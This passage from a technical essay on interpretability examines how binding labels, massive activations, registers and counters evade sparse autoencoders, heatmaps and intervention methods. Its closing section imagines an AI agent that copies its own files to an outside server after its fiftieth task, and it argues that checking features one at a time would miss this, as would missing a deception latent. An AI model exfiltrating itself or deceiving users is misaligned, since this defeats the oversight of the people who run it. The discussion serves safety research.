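The original story mentions Bob's drink, beer, and then Carla's, coffee. The question is about Carla, so the answer is "coffee". A second story mentions Carla first and gives her tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second story's prompt into the same place in the original. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as expected if the activations contained the answer itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which was the answer to neither prompt. In those layers, the activations must have specified "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

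This internal variable has a clear role and exists for only part of a forward pass. The "beer" result is the same kind of evidence as the modulo-7 program's output of 5 after the change to its counter, because only a particular account of the variable predicts it. But according to that account, the variable holds an order of mention, which anyone can check in the text.

Prakash and colleagues also found evidence of a label for sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Between layers 24 and 31, the model's answer changed when the activations of both that sentence and the question and answer were replaced, but not when only one set was. This would be expected if each set held a copy of the label and the copies had to match. The experiments don't establish what information the label retrieves. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) investigates a similar index that marks the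 setting in which a statement holds, such as reality or a picture.

### Order of facts

"Order" could mean the order of the names, the facts or the tokens. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) separates these possibilities in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. After a question about such a person, the activations were closer to the average for the fact's position than to the average for the name's in 96 to 99 per cent of cases.

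Zhou then computed the average change in the activations when a question switches from one fact to another, and added it to the activations for questions about new lists of four facts. For example, adding the change from the first fact to the second should make the model answer a question about the first person with the second person's food. Qwen gave the intended answer in 84.1 per cent of cases, Gemma in 53.9 per cent and Llama in 36.2 per cent. Adding random directions almost never produced the intended answer. When filler text separated the facts, the change in Qwen mostly followed the order of the facts rather than their distance in tokens. This pattern was weaker in Gemma and Llama.

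*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible result. The structure of such an index persists when the text later mentions the items in a different order, which suggests that the index records the order in which the text introduces them.

Training seems to produce this organisation early. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, the activations following a question still depended on the person's name after 5 billion tokens of training. By 42 billion tokens, they followed the order of the facts, although the model answered only half the questions correctly.

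Order of mention is still only a partial reading. It explained 66 per cent of the variation between questions in Qwen, 49 per cent in Llama and 29 per cent in Gemma. It also works less well for long lists, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Their method was to copy activations between prompts chosen so that each explanation predicts a different answer. One prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The other is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" If we copy the activations at the last token of the Ann prompt into the Tim prompt, the answer depends on what they contain:

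| Content of the copied activations | Answer to the Tim prompt |
|---|---|
| The order of the pair: "second" | jam |
| The person in the question: "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to the answer: "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

Models used all three kinds of content. With 20 groups of items, order alone decided the answer for groups at the beginning and end of the list. It accounted for about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle, where wrong answers tended to come from neighbouring groups. A formula that combined all three predicted the spread of one model's answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Order alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

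The pointer to the answer is different from the answer itself. When the researchers copied a pointer to "cod" into a prompt that did not mention cod, the model did not answer "cod". Copying the activations from one layer later, which held the answer, did produce "cod". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds separate subspaces for order and names in the vectors that attention heads compare.

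The two additional kinds of content are easier to read than an arbitrary label because one refers to a word in the question and the other to a word in the answer. The long-list results therefore limit the role of order, but they don't add support for labels that describe nothing.

A binding label is a function of the input, like every variable in a deterministic network. At least in short lists, it can also be described briefly in terms of the input, as "belongs to the second fact". The claim that a binding label can be described only by its role is therefore false for the labels models normally assign. These labels are similar to the "*n*th item in a list" feature, which Smith exempted from his argument.

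The role description is roughly that the model gives two related items matching labels, and when a question mentions one item, attention retrieves the other by its label. This description covers cases that the input reading doesn't. It still holds for the labels that Feng and Steinhardt made with negative coefficients, which needn't match any order of mention. It also helps to explain the mistakes in the middle of long lists. Zhou found that later labels lie closer together, and that a label's distance from its nearest neighbour predicted how reliably an intervention reached the right fact (*R*² = 0.82). The labels for the seventh and eighth facts may therefore be too close for the model to distinguish, even though "seventh fact" and "eighth fact" are distinct descriptions of the text.

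### Very large activations that hardly vary

A variable that has the same value for every text cannot describe what a particular text says. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that many language models contain a few such variables, with enormous values. In LLaMA2-7B, a short prompt produces about 40,000 activations at a given layer. Most are smaller than 1, but up to four are far larger, and the largest averages about 2,557. These large activations always occupy the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces their appearance to a single layer, after which their direction remains stable.

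Sun and colleagues set these *massive activations* to zero at the layer where they first appear, and in a separate test to their average over 100 texts. The perplexities (lower is better) are for Wikipedia text, and the accuracies are averages over five sets of questions:

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
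| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The model depends heavily on these values, but not on their small differences between texts. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. Swapping the constants between two texts would probably have had no effect, because the swap would barely change them. Interchange interventions between inputs can therefore miss a constant for the same reason that they can miss an iteration counter, and revealing this one required a value outside the model's normal range.

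### What the constants do

In the layers after the massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that hold them. Researchers call such tokens *attention sinks*. A likely reason is that the weights an attention head gives to the tokens must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. Each weight is

*e*<sup>score of the token</sup> / (sum of *e*<sup>score</sup> over all tokens).

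Suppose ten ordinary tokens each score −4 and a sink scores 1. The sink gets 94 per cent of the attention weight. Without it, each of the ten tokens would get 10 per cent, and the head would add a mixture of their irrelevant information to the residual stream. If one of the ten is relevant and scores 5 instead, it gets 98 per cent despite the sink. The sink lets the head add almost nothing unless a token is relevant.

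Sun and colleagues measured what the sinks add to the residual stream and found nearly the same vector at every token and across different texts. The sinks therefore work like a *bias*, a fixed number or vector that a network adds regardless of the input. To test this, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models in which each attention head had an extra learned key and value independent of the text. These models performed as well as ordinary ones and developed no massive activations. A model can therefore learn the same task without these constants, even though a trained model that has them may collapse when they are removed.

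Researchers still disagree about why ordinary training produces massive activations and attention sinks. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that the two occur together mainly because of where transformers rescale their vectors. Another is that sinks stop the tokens' vectors from becoming too alike over many layers, and a third is that massive activations regulate training. There is also a proof that a computation needs a sink if it should act only when a trigger is present. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes work on "dormant" heads, which attend mostly to sinks and seem redundant. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), massive activations also compress the model's representations in the middle layers, because one token's vector becomes so much longer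 than the others.

Massive activations and sinks can also occur separately. One change to attention adds 1 to the sum in the denominator, so the weights no longer have to add up to 1. In the example without a sink, the ten irrelevant tokens would then share only 15 per cent of the weight. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* notes that this change removes the sink but leaves the massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a change to the gradients during training that suppresses massive activations while the sinks persist. A massive activation is therefore one way to produce a sink, and it may have other effects.

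All these explanations describe the role of massive activations, which could be summarized as "draws attention away from irrelevant tokens and adds a fixed vector". The value of a massive activation is a function of the input only in the trivial sense that a constant is, so it has no useful description in terms of the input. It has none in terms of the output either, because removing it damages the model's predictions in general. Massive activations therefore come closer than binding labels to being variables that can be described only by their role.

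The two entries are large at the first token and the first full stop, so their location does correspond to something in the input. A researcher who saw these positions on a dashboard might label the entries "start of text". That label would be correct for the examples shown but would not explain why the model fails without the entries.

The constants are still a poor match for a loop counter. A counter changes as a computation proceeds, and later steps depend on its value. A massive activation stays the same through most of the layers, so it behaves more like a parameter stored among the activations. Massive activations show that a network can depend on an activation that describes nothing in the text, but they don't show that networks use such activations to track their own progress.

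### Image patches as storage

Transformers that process images cut each picture into small patches and treat these as tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reports that a few patches acquire unusually long vectors inside the network. These patches tend to lie in areas with little content, such as a plain background. A classifier given the vector of just one of these patches was much better at identifying what the image showed than one given the vector of an ordinary patch. The network seems to use these low-content patches to store information about the whole image.

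The proposed remedy was to add a few extra tokens, called *registers*, which contain no part of the image and which the network discards before it produces its output. The long vectors then no longer appear in the image patches. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes registers as placeholders that let the network compute internally without altering the image tokens. A register is therefore a location that corresponds to nothing in the input or output, but its contents may still correspond to something in the input, such as the fact that the picture shows a dog.

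Sun and colleagues doubt that the contents of registers matter much. They replaced every register's activations at every layer with averages over 10,000 images, which removes all information about the current image. Across four sizes of the image model DINOv2, accuracy at naming the subject of a picture changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. They concluded that registers act as biases, like the massive activations in language models. In the largest DINOv2 model, the massive activations occur in a single register.

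*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (2026) complicates this conclusion. Its analysis of DINOv2 suggests that features in the registers correspond to high-level visual concepts, while those in the long-vector patches relate more to structure and texture. These results are compatible if the registers contain information about the image that the network doesn't need to name the image's subject. Similarly, a count can be read from some language models at the end of a prompt even though it has no effect on the answer. The registers' information might still matter for tasks that Sun and colleagues' test did not cover, such as outlining objects.

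How the network uses this storage matters more than where it is. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and shows that registers added after training work about as well as trained ones. A role description would therefore name the neurons that write to the storage and the attention heads that read from it, whichever token holds it. The part that stays constant has no other short description, but the part that varies with the image can also be described in terms of the input.

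## Why describing features one at a time is harder for such variables

Researchers worked out the roles of binding labels and massive activations by changing them and observing the output. Most work on large models instead starts from an SAE, taking one latent at a time and naming it after the text that activates it or the tokens it promotes. This procedure can miss a variable that can be described only by its role. This can happen in several ways, the simplest being that the SAE has no latent for the variable.

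### A constant disappears into the bias

Many SAEs add a fixed vector **b**, the output bias, to every reconstruction:

**x̂** = **b** + *c*₁**f**₁ + *c*₂**f**₂ + …

The sparsity penalty applies to the strengths *c* but not to the bias **b**, so storing a constant in the bias results in a lower penalty than giving it a latent.

As a small example, take activations with two entries. The first holds the number of completed steps, which is always 2 at this layer. The second is 1 if the text is about football and 0 otherwise. Four texts, one of them about football, give the vectors (2, 0), (2, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1). Two different SAEs, both with directions of length 1, can rebuild them perfectly:

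| | Count in the bias | Count in a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Output bias | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Strengths of the count latent | no such latent | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Strengths of the football latent | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of all strengths | 1 | 9 |

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) penalises the sum of its latents' activations, so a count that is the same on every token ends up in the output bias, which no dashboard shows. The SAE that Cunningham and colleagues used has no output bias and would need a latent for the count. That latent would be equally active on every token, so the top examples on its dashboard would be an arbitrary sample of text.

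The usual measure of an SAE's quality wouldn't reveal the gap either. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of tests on artificial data, defines *explained variance* as

*R*² = 1 − E‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / (E‖**x**‖² − ‖E**x**‖²),

where E is the average over inputs. In the example, the denominator is 4.25 − 4.0625 = 0.1875. It would still be 0.1875 if the count were 200, because subtracting the squared average removes whatever is constant. An SAE can therefore score a perfect 1 without a latent for the count.

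In a looped model, researchers could partly solve this problem by training a single SAE on activations from several loops. The count would then vary, and the SAE could learn a latent for it. However, a dashboard that showed only text would list the same word of the same prompt at several different strengths without showing why they differed, so the reader would also need to see the loop number.

### Examples with nothing in common

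A variable that differs between inputs can get its own latent and still be unreadable. Imagine a latent that is active whenever a model has two steps of reasoning left. It might be active on a question about somebody's grandmother, on a sum with three terms, and on a request for the capital of the country where a certain tower stands. If the number of steps left has nothing to do with the subject, then

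*P*(topic | latent active) = *P*(topic)

for every topic. Arabic script, for example, would be no more common among this latent's tokens than in the training data as a whole. Someone reading the examples might write "questions", or give up.

A reader who thinks to count the steps in each example can find the answer. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues could tell Haiku's line-break latents apart only after creating text to test for line length.

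Labels with an arbitrary code raise a different problem. A model might mark the two pairs in each text with opposite vectors, chosen afresh for each text. In four texts, the second pair's mark might be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), so no direction stands for "second pair". A latent with direction (1, 0) would be active on the second pair in one text, on the first pair in another, and on neither in the other two. The examples that activate it would have no common content or position. They would be similar only in that each shows two items that belong together in its text, which a description such as "cities" or "second item" cannot express. The binding labels that researchers have found mostly avoid this problem because they follow the order of the facts.

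### A latent labelled "loop counters"

A latent can have a label that mentions loop counters without being a loop counter itself. Neuronpedia, a public website of dashboards, labels a latent from layer 24 of Google's open model Gemma 3 12B "loop counters and indexing variables". A language model wrote this label, and another described the same latent as responding to numbers, comparisons and other numeric expressions. The latent raises the scores of "++;", which ends an instruction to add one to a variable in many programming languages, and of "Count", "nCount" and the German and Spanish words for "number". It lowers the scores of words for "or" in English, Japanese and Bengali, an effect that neither description covers.

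This suggests that the latent is for text about counting, especially in program code. Such a latent can be interpreted in terms of both the input and the output, like the Arabic-script latent. Gemma could use it to complete a loop that somebody else wrote without counting anything itself. We can also rule out that the latent counts Gemma's own completed layers, because that count would be the same on every token at layer 24, and the latent is inactive on 99.7 per cent of tokens.

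### Heatmaps for counters built by hand

Interpretability methods are hard to judge on a trained network because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) avoids this problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand. It tests *attribution methods*, which score each input token by its contribution to the output and display the scores as a heatmap. These methods don't use latents, but they also explain a network in terms of its input.

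One network reads a string of *a*'s and *b*'s and decides whether there are more *a*'s. It has a single memory cell, which goes up by a fixed amount at each *a* and down by the same amount at each *b*. A correct heatmap should give all letters scores of about the same size, positive for *a* and negative for *b*. Hao tried five methods:

- *Occlusion* replaces a token with zeros and measures how much the output changes. The signs were right, but the less frequent letter got smaller scores.
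- *Saliency* uses the derivative of the output with respect to the input. It gave every letter a score of zero.
- *Gradient × input* multiplies that derivative by the input. It fully met expectations.
- *Integrated gradients* averages such derivatives along a path from an empty input to the real one. It also fully met expectations.
- *Layer-wise relevance propagation* passes the output's score back through the network in proportion to the values it finds there. It left parts of some strings blank.

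Saliency failed because it scores each letter by adding up the derivatives for the letter's two vector entries, and these cancel. The network receives an *a* as (1, 0) and a *b* as (0, 1), and the counter depends on the difference between the two entries, so their derivatives are equal and opposite.

Relevance propagation failed wherever the string so far contained equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s. The counter is then at 0, so no relevance passes further back, although 0 is as informative a value as any other. To confirm this explanation, Hao made the network's gates less exact, so that the counter missed 0 by a small amount:

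| Average counter value where it should be 0 | −0.0087 | −0.0013 | −0.00018 | −0.0000033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy | 90.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Strings with a blank heatmap up to that point | 0.2% | 6.5% | 42.1% | 99.8% |

The better the network counted, the less the heatmap showed.

Counters were not the hardest case, however. For another task, Hao built two networks that give the same answers by different means. The task is to say whether a string contains *a* before *b*, *b* before *c*, *c* before *d* or *d* before *c*, with any letters in between. One network uses seven counters and the other imitates a finite-state machine. To compare the heatmaps, Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score until none of these patterns remained. A good heatmap should get there after few removals. The table gives the average share of the string removed, in per cent:

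| Method | Network with counters | Network with states |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the network with counters but was hardly better than chance on the network with states. None of the five methods produced the expected heatmaps for the network with states. A heatmap can therefore depend on internal variables that cannot be inferred from the network's answers, so interpreting it requires some idea of the program the network implements.

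These are all token counters. Even a perfect attribution method would reveal little about the iteration counter in the modulo-7 program. After two steps, changing *x* leaves *i* at 2, so the correct heatmap for *i* at that point gives *x* a score of zero.

### High scores on random networks

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well a language model can describe its latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score reflects what a network has learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both the trained and the random models.

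The scoring resembled Bricken and colleagues' automated test, but the language model used a latent's explanation to judge whether marked tokens activated it. In many settings, latents from random models scored about as well as those from trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word entered the model as a new random vector.

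A random network can score well because it keeps much of the structure of its input. The same word enters as the same vector each time, and random layers transform it in much the same way, so an SAE can find latents for individual words. The latents from random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is insufficient evidence that SAEs on trained models find anything of interest, not that they find nothing.

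The score is also biased against the variables discussed here. Latents that can be interpreted in terms of the input raise the average, and a random network can supply many of these, while a latent for an iteration counter would lower it. Choosing SAEs by this score could therefore favor those that represent such variables worst. Measuring how many different tokens a latent responds to would not identify a counter either. A counter latent would respond to many, but so did the latents in the control, where the input was noise.

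Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They fixed either the latents' directions or their activation patterns at random values and compared the result with fully trained SAEs:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a property from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
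| Changing the model's behaviour through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also built artificial activations from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. An SAE could therefore miss a counter for reasons unrelated to whether the counter corresponds to anything in the input, so it is risky to conclude that a network has no counter because an SAE didn't find one.

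### Latents that are active much of the time

SAE latents should in theory be rarely active, but some are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. The dashboards of these *dense latents* tend to make little sense, and researchers have suspected that the latents are by-products of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They removed the dense latents' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE developed hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new SAE developed dense latents as usual. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's own activations.

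Many of the SAE latents for these variables come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Someone who examined only one latent of a pair would miss either the variable's positive values or its negative ones.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found plausible functions for several groups of dense latents. Some are token counters that track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. It makes sense for these to be active so often, because a model needs its approximate position at every token. Others promote or suppress tokens that begin with a certain letter.

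Another group of latents resembles the imagined label with an arbitrary code. These latents stay active over long stretches of text. Within a pair, the active latent often changes when the topic does, but the topics differ between texts. For one pair in layer 12, the topics were facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another.

To see whether these latents affect the output, the researchers strengthened one latent of a pair while the model continued a text. A language model then judged which of the two topics the continuation was closer to. For several pairs, strengthening a latent moved the continuation towards the topic it had marked earlier in the same text. For the casino pair, the judge found 4.3 per cent of cases unclear when it compared the continuations with examples from the same text, and 71.1 per cent when the examples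 came from other texts. One would expect this if the latent means something like "the topic marked earlier in this text". The researchers say the result does not prove such a binding mechanism, and that the latents might instead stand for general properties that are hard to name.

The last group is the hardest to describe with dashboards. Some dense latents in layer 25 lie largely in directions that contribute almost nothing when the final step turns a vector into token scores. The text that activates them shows no clear pattern, and the tokens they promote are mostly meaningless ones that rarely appeared in training. But removing the most influential of these latents greatly changed how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

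The effect comes from the rescaling just before the final step, which divides the vector by its typical size. A simplified example has three entries. The first two are the scores of two tokens, and the final step ignores the third:

| Vector | Typical size (root mean square) | Scores after rescaling | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 1.83 | 1.64 and 0.55 | 75% |
| (3, 1, 9) | 5.51 | 0.54 and 0.18 | 59% |

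The ignored entry makes the model less certain without favouring either token. When the researchers held the rescaling fixed, removing the latent had much less effect, as expected if this explanation is correct. The latent can be interpreted by its effect on the output after all, as something like "how uncertain the prediction is", but a list of promoted tokens could not have shown this. To find it, the researchers had to know about the rescaling step and intervene on it.

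### Describing a latent by its effects

A latent's effects on the output may make sense even when the text that activates it does not. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual labels with two kinds based on output. One uses the tokens that the latent's direction promotes, as on a dashboard. The other uses the tokens whose scores change most, on average over random prompts, when the researchers set the latent to a high value.

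To test whether a label predicts a latent's effect, researchers strengthened three latents in turn and asked a language model which of the resulting texts matched the label. Random guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. For latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, labels based on the text that activates a latent succeeded 49 per cent of the time, and labels based on its effect on the output succeeded 55 to 57 per cent of the time. Labels based on activating text were better at predicting which inputs activate a latent. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best on both tests. For example, one latent is active on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war in the output, so together the evidence suggests that it stands for things like trade wars and bidding wars.

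Output-based labels also helped find inputs for latents that no text in a large collection had activated. The researchers wrote prompts from the tokens that these latents promote and activated 62 per cent of those in the residual stream. A latent that looks inactive or obscure on one collection of text may therefore have an ordinary meaning.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that their methods can only describe what the model's vocabulary can express and may struggle with features such as position. A loop counter would be harder still, because its effect depends on the other variables. In the modulo-7 program with *n* = 5, setting *i* from 2 to 4 after two steps changes the answer for every starting value:

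| Starting value *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with *i* unchanged | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Output with *i* set to 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each number from 1 to 6 is the answer once before the change and once after it. If a network gives its chosen answer the same score each time, the average change in every number's score is zero. Someone who averages over prompts would conclude that the counter promotes nothing, even though changing it makes all six answers wrong. To see its effect, one has to compare each output with the program's prediction for that *x*.

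### Structure over time

An SAE's training objective sums errors and penalties over separate activation vectors, so shuffling the vectors doesn't change the total. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the latents at one token are independent of those at every other token. The objective therefore ignores the order of a counter's states, which is important evidence of what they mean. A state means "4" because it comes after the state for "3" and before the state for "5".

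Real activations are far from independent across tokens. In the models that Lubana and colleagues examined, the preceding tokens' activations accounted for up to about 80 per cent of the variance at the current token. Activations also took up more dimensions later in a text, but SAEs are designed on the assumption that about the same number of latents suffices everywhere. If that number is too small, the SAE has to divide a continuous shape into regions and give neighbouring points different latents. Haiku's curved character count may be an example.

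Their alternative, *Temporal Feature Analysis*, splits each activation vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. Only the new part has to be sparse. They report that the predictable part follows slow changes, such as the events in a story, and that it correctly handles sentences whose opening words suggest the wrong grammatical structure. Ordinary SAEs did noticeably worse on these tasks.

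Such a method could suit token counters, since the number of characters so far is largely predictable from the preceding tokens. It would help little with an iteration counter, which changes within a forward pass, because the method treats the order of tokens as time. A version for looped models could predict each loop's activations from the previous loop's. A perfect counter would then be entirely in the predictable part, but a researcher would still have to recognise it there.

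### What interventions add

Researchers can test a variable by intervening on it, without finding what the examples have in common. If the variable counts steps, copying its value from a later step into an earlier one should end the computation early, whatever the text is about. But researchers still have to propose the variable first, even when they use distributed alignment search.

The search also requires deciding how flexible the *alignment map* may be, the reversible function that re-expresses a network's activations so that particular coordinates stand for particular variables. Treating single neurons as variables can be too rigid, as it was for the two neurons that tracked the count in one of Grant and colleagues' LSTMs. A rotation is more flexible, and a neural network is more flexible still.

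Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Every layer's activations still distinguish every input.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
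4. The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The matching works because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. If the activations still identify the whole input, a flexible map can calculate any variable from them. After the swap, the reverse map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. So a network that solved the modulo-7 problem by repeated squaring could pass a test for a loop counter, because the map would calculate a count that the network never uses.

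Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. In their language task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The hypothesised algorithm has one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. When the researchers used a neural network as the map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy, although they could not do the task. The researchers measured accuracy on examples not used to train the map, so memorised swaps do not explain the result.

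Simpler maps were more informative. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, rotation-like linear maps were nearly perfect only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy on the task. Simpler nonlinear maps also began to work as training went on. A simple map that works on a trained network but not on a random one is therefore meaningful evidence, because the map can't have supplied the algorithm on its own. The theorem also does not guarantee that anyone could learn the perfect map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new kinds of input.

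Researchers who use only linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores in a way no linear map can isolate. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance this risk against the opposite one. The restriction may matter less in practice, because a linear map can isolate the few dimensions that contain a curve, such as the one for Haiku's character count.

Some ambiguities remain even with a simple map. Joshi and colleagues point out that if two properties always change together in the available data, no analysis of those data can separate them. In a looped model, for example, the model's confidence in its answer usually rises as it completes more loops. To know which of the two an intervention had changed, researchers would need cases where they do not rise together, such as prompts that leave the model uncertain after many loops.

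### Weights and words

Some methods decompose the network's parameters instead of using a dictionary of activation directions. They look for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few mattering for any given input. This could help with a count that is the same for every input. Such a count has no variance in the activations at one layer, but the operation that adds one to it has to be somewhere in the weights. In a looped model, it would be the same operation in every loop. To recognise the component as part of a counter, someone would still have to look at what the other components do with its result.

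By 2026, Neuronpedia also listed "natural language autoencoders" among its new tools. These are designed to turn an activation vector into text and then rebuild the vector from that text. Bricken and colleagues had considered a similar test, in which written explanations alone would have to reproduce the activations, but thought it would take too many resources.

In principle, the description could read "three of five steps done", which no list of tokens can express. But the component that rebuilds the vector could supply constants, as an SAE's bias does, so the description wouldn't have to mention them. A fluent description could also be a good guess based on the subject of the prompt. One way to test this is to change the count in the activations and check whether the description changes with it. If it does, the description depends on the count, but a separate intervention would be needed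 to show that the model does too.

### Checking every feature for safety

Elhage and colleagues discussed one ambition behind feature dictionaries, which is to list all of a model's features and check each one for safety. The strongest version of this plan would certify a model as safe if every description on the list were harmless. This version fails for internal variables because the list may omit or misdescribe them. Even a complete and accurate list would not be enough. For example, an AI agent that copies its own files to an outside server after its fiftieth task would have variables for a count of tasks, a comparison with 50 and an instruction to copy files, all of which also occur in ordinary backup software. The danger comes from how these variables are connected, so checking them one at a time would miss it.

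Some ways a variable can be left off the list are more dangerous than others. If a model behaves badly on some inputs and well on others, something in its activations must differ between them, so a constant that an SAE has absorbed into its bias cannot by itself be what triggers the bad behavior. The greater risk is a variable that changes between inputs but whose examples seem to have nothing in common, because a reviewer might dismiss its latent as noise.

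Researchers can still use an incomplete list of latents to look for particular dangers. If they find a latent that seems to stand for deceiving the user, and confirm by intervening on it that it changes the model's behaviour accordingly, the finding doesn't depend on what the rest of the list contains. Failing to find such a latent would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

Another version of the plan would check operations as well as features, by recording what sets each variable, what reads it and what happens when its value changes. This could in principle cover a loop counter or the agent's count of tasks. But researchers would have to understand the procedures that involve these variables, and the original plan was appealing because it let them check each feature without that understanding.
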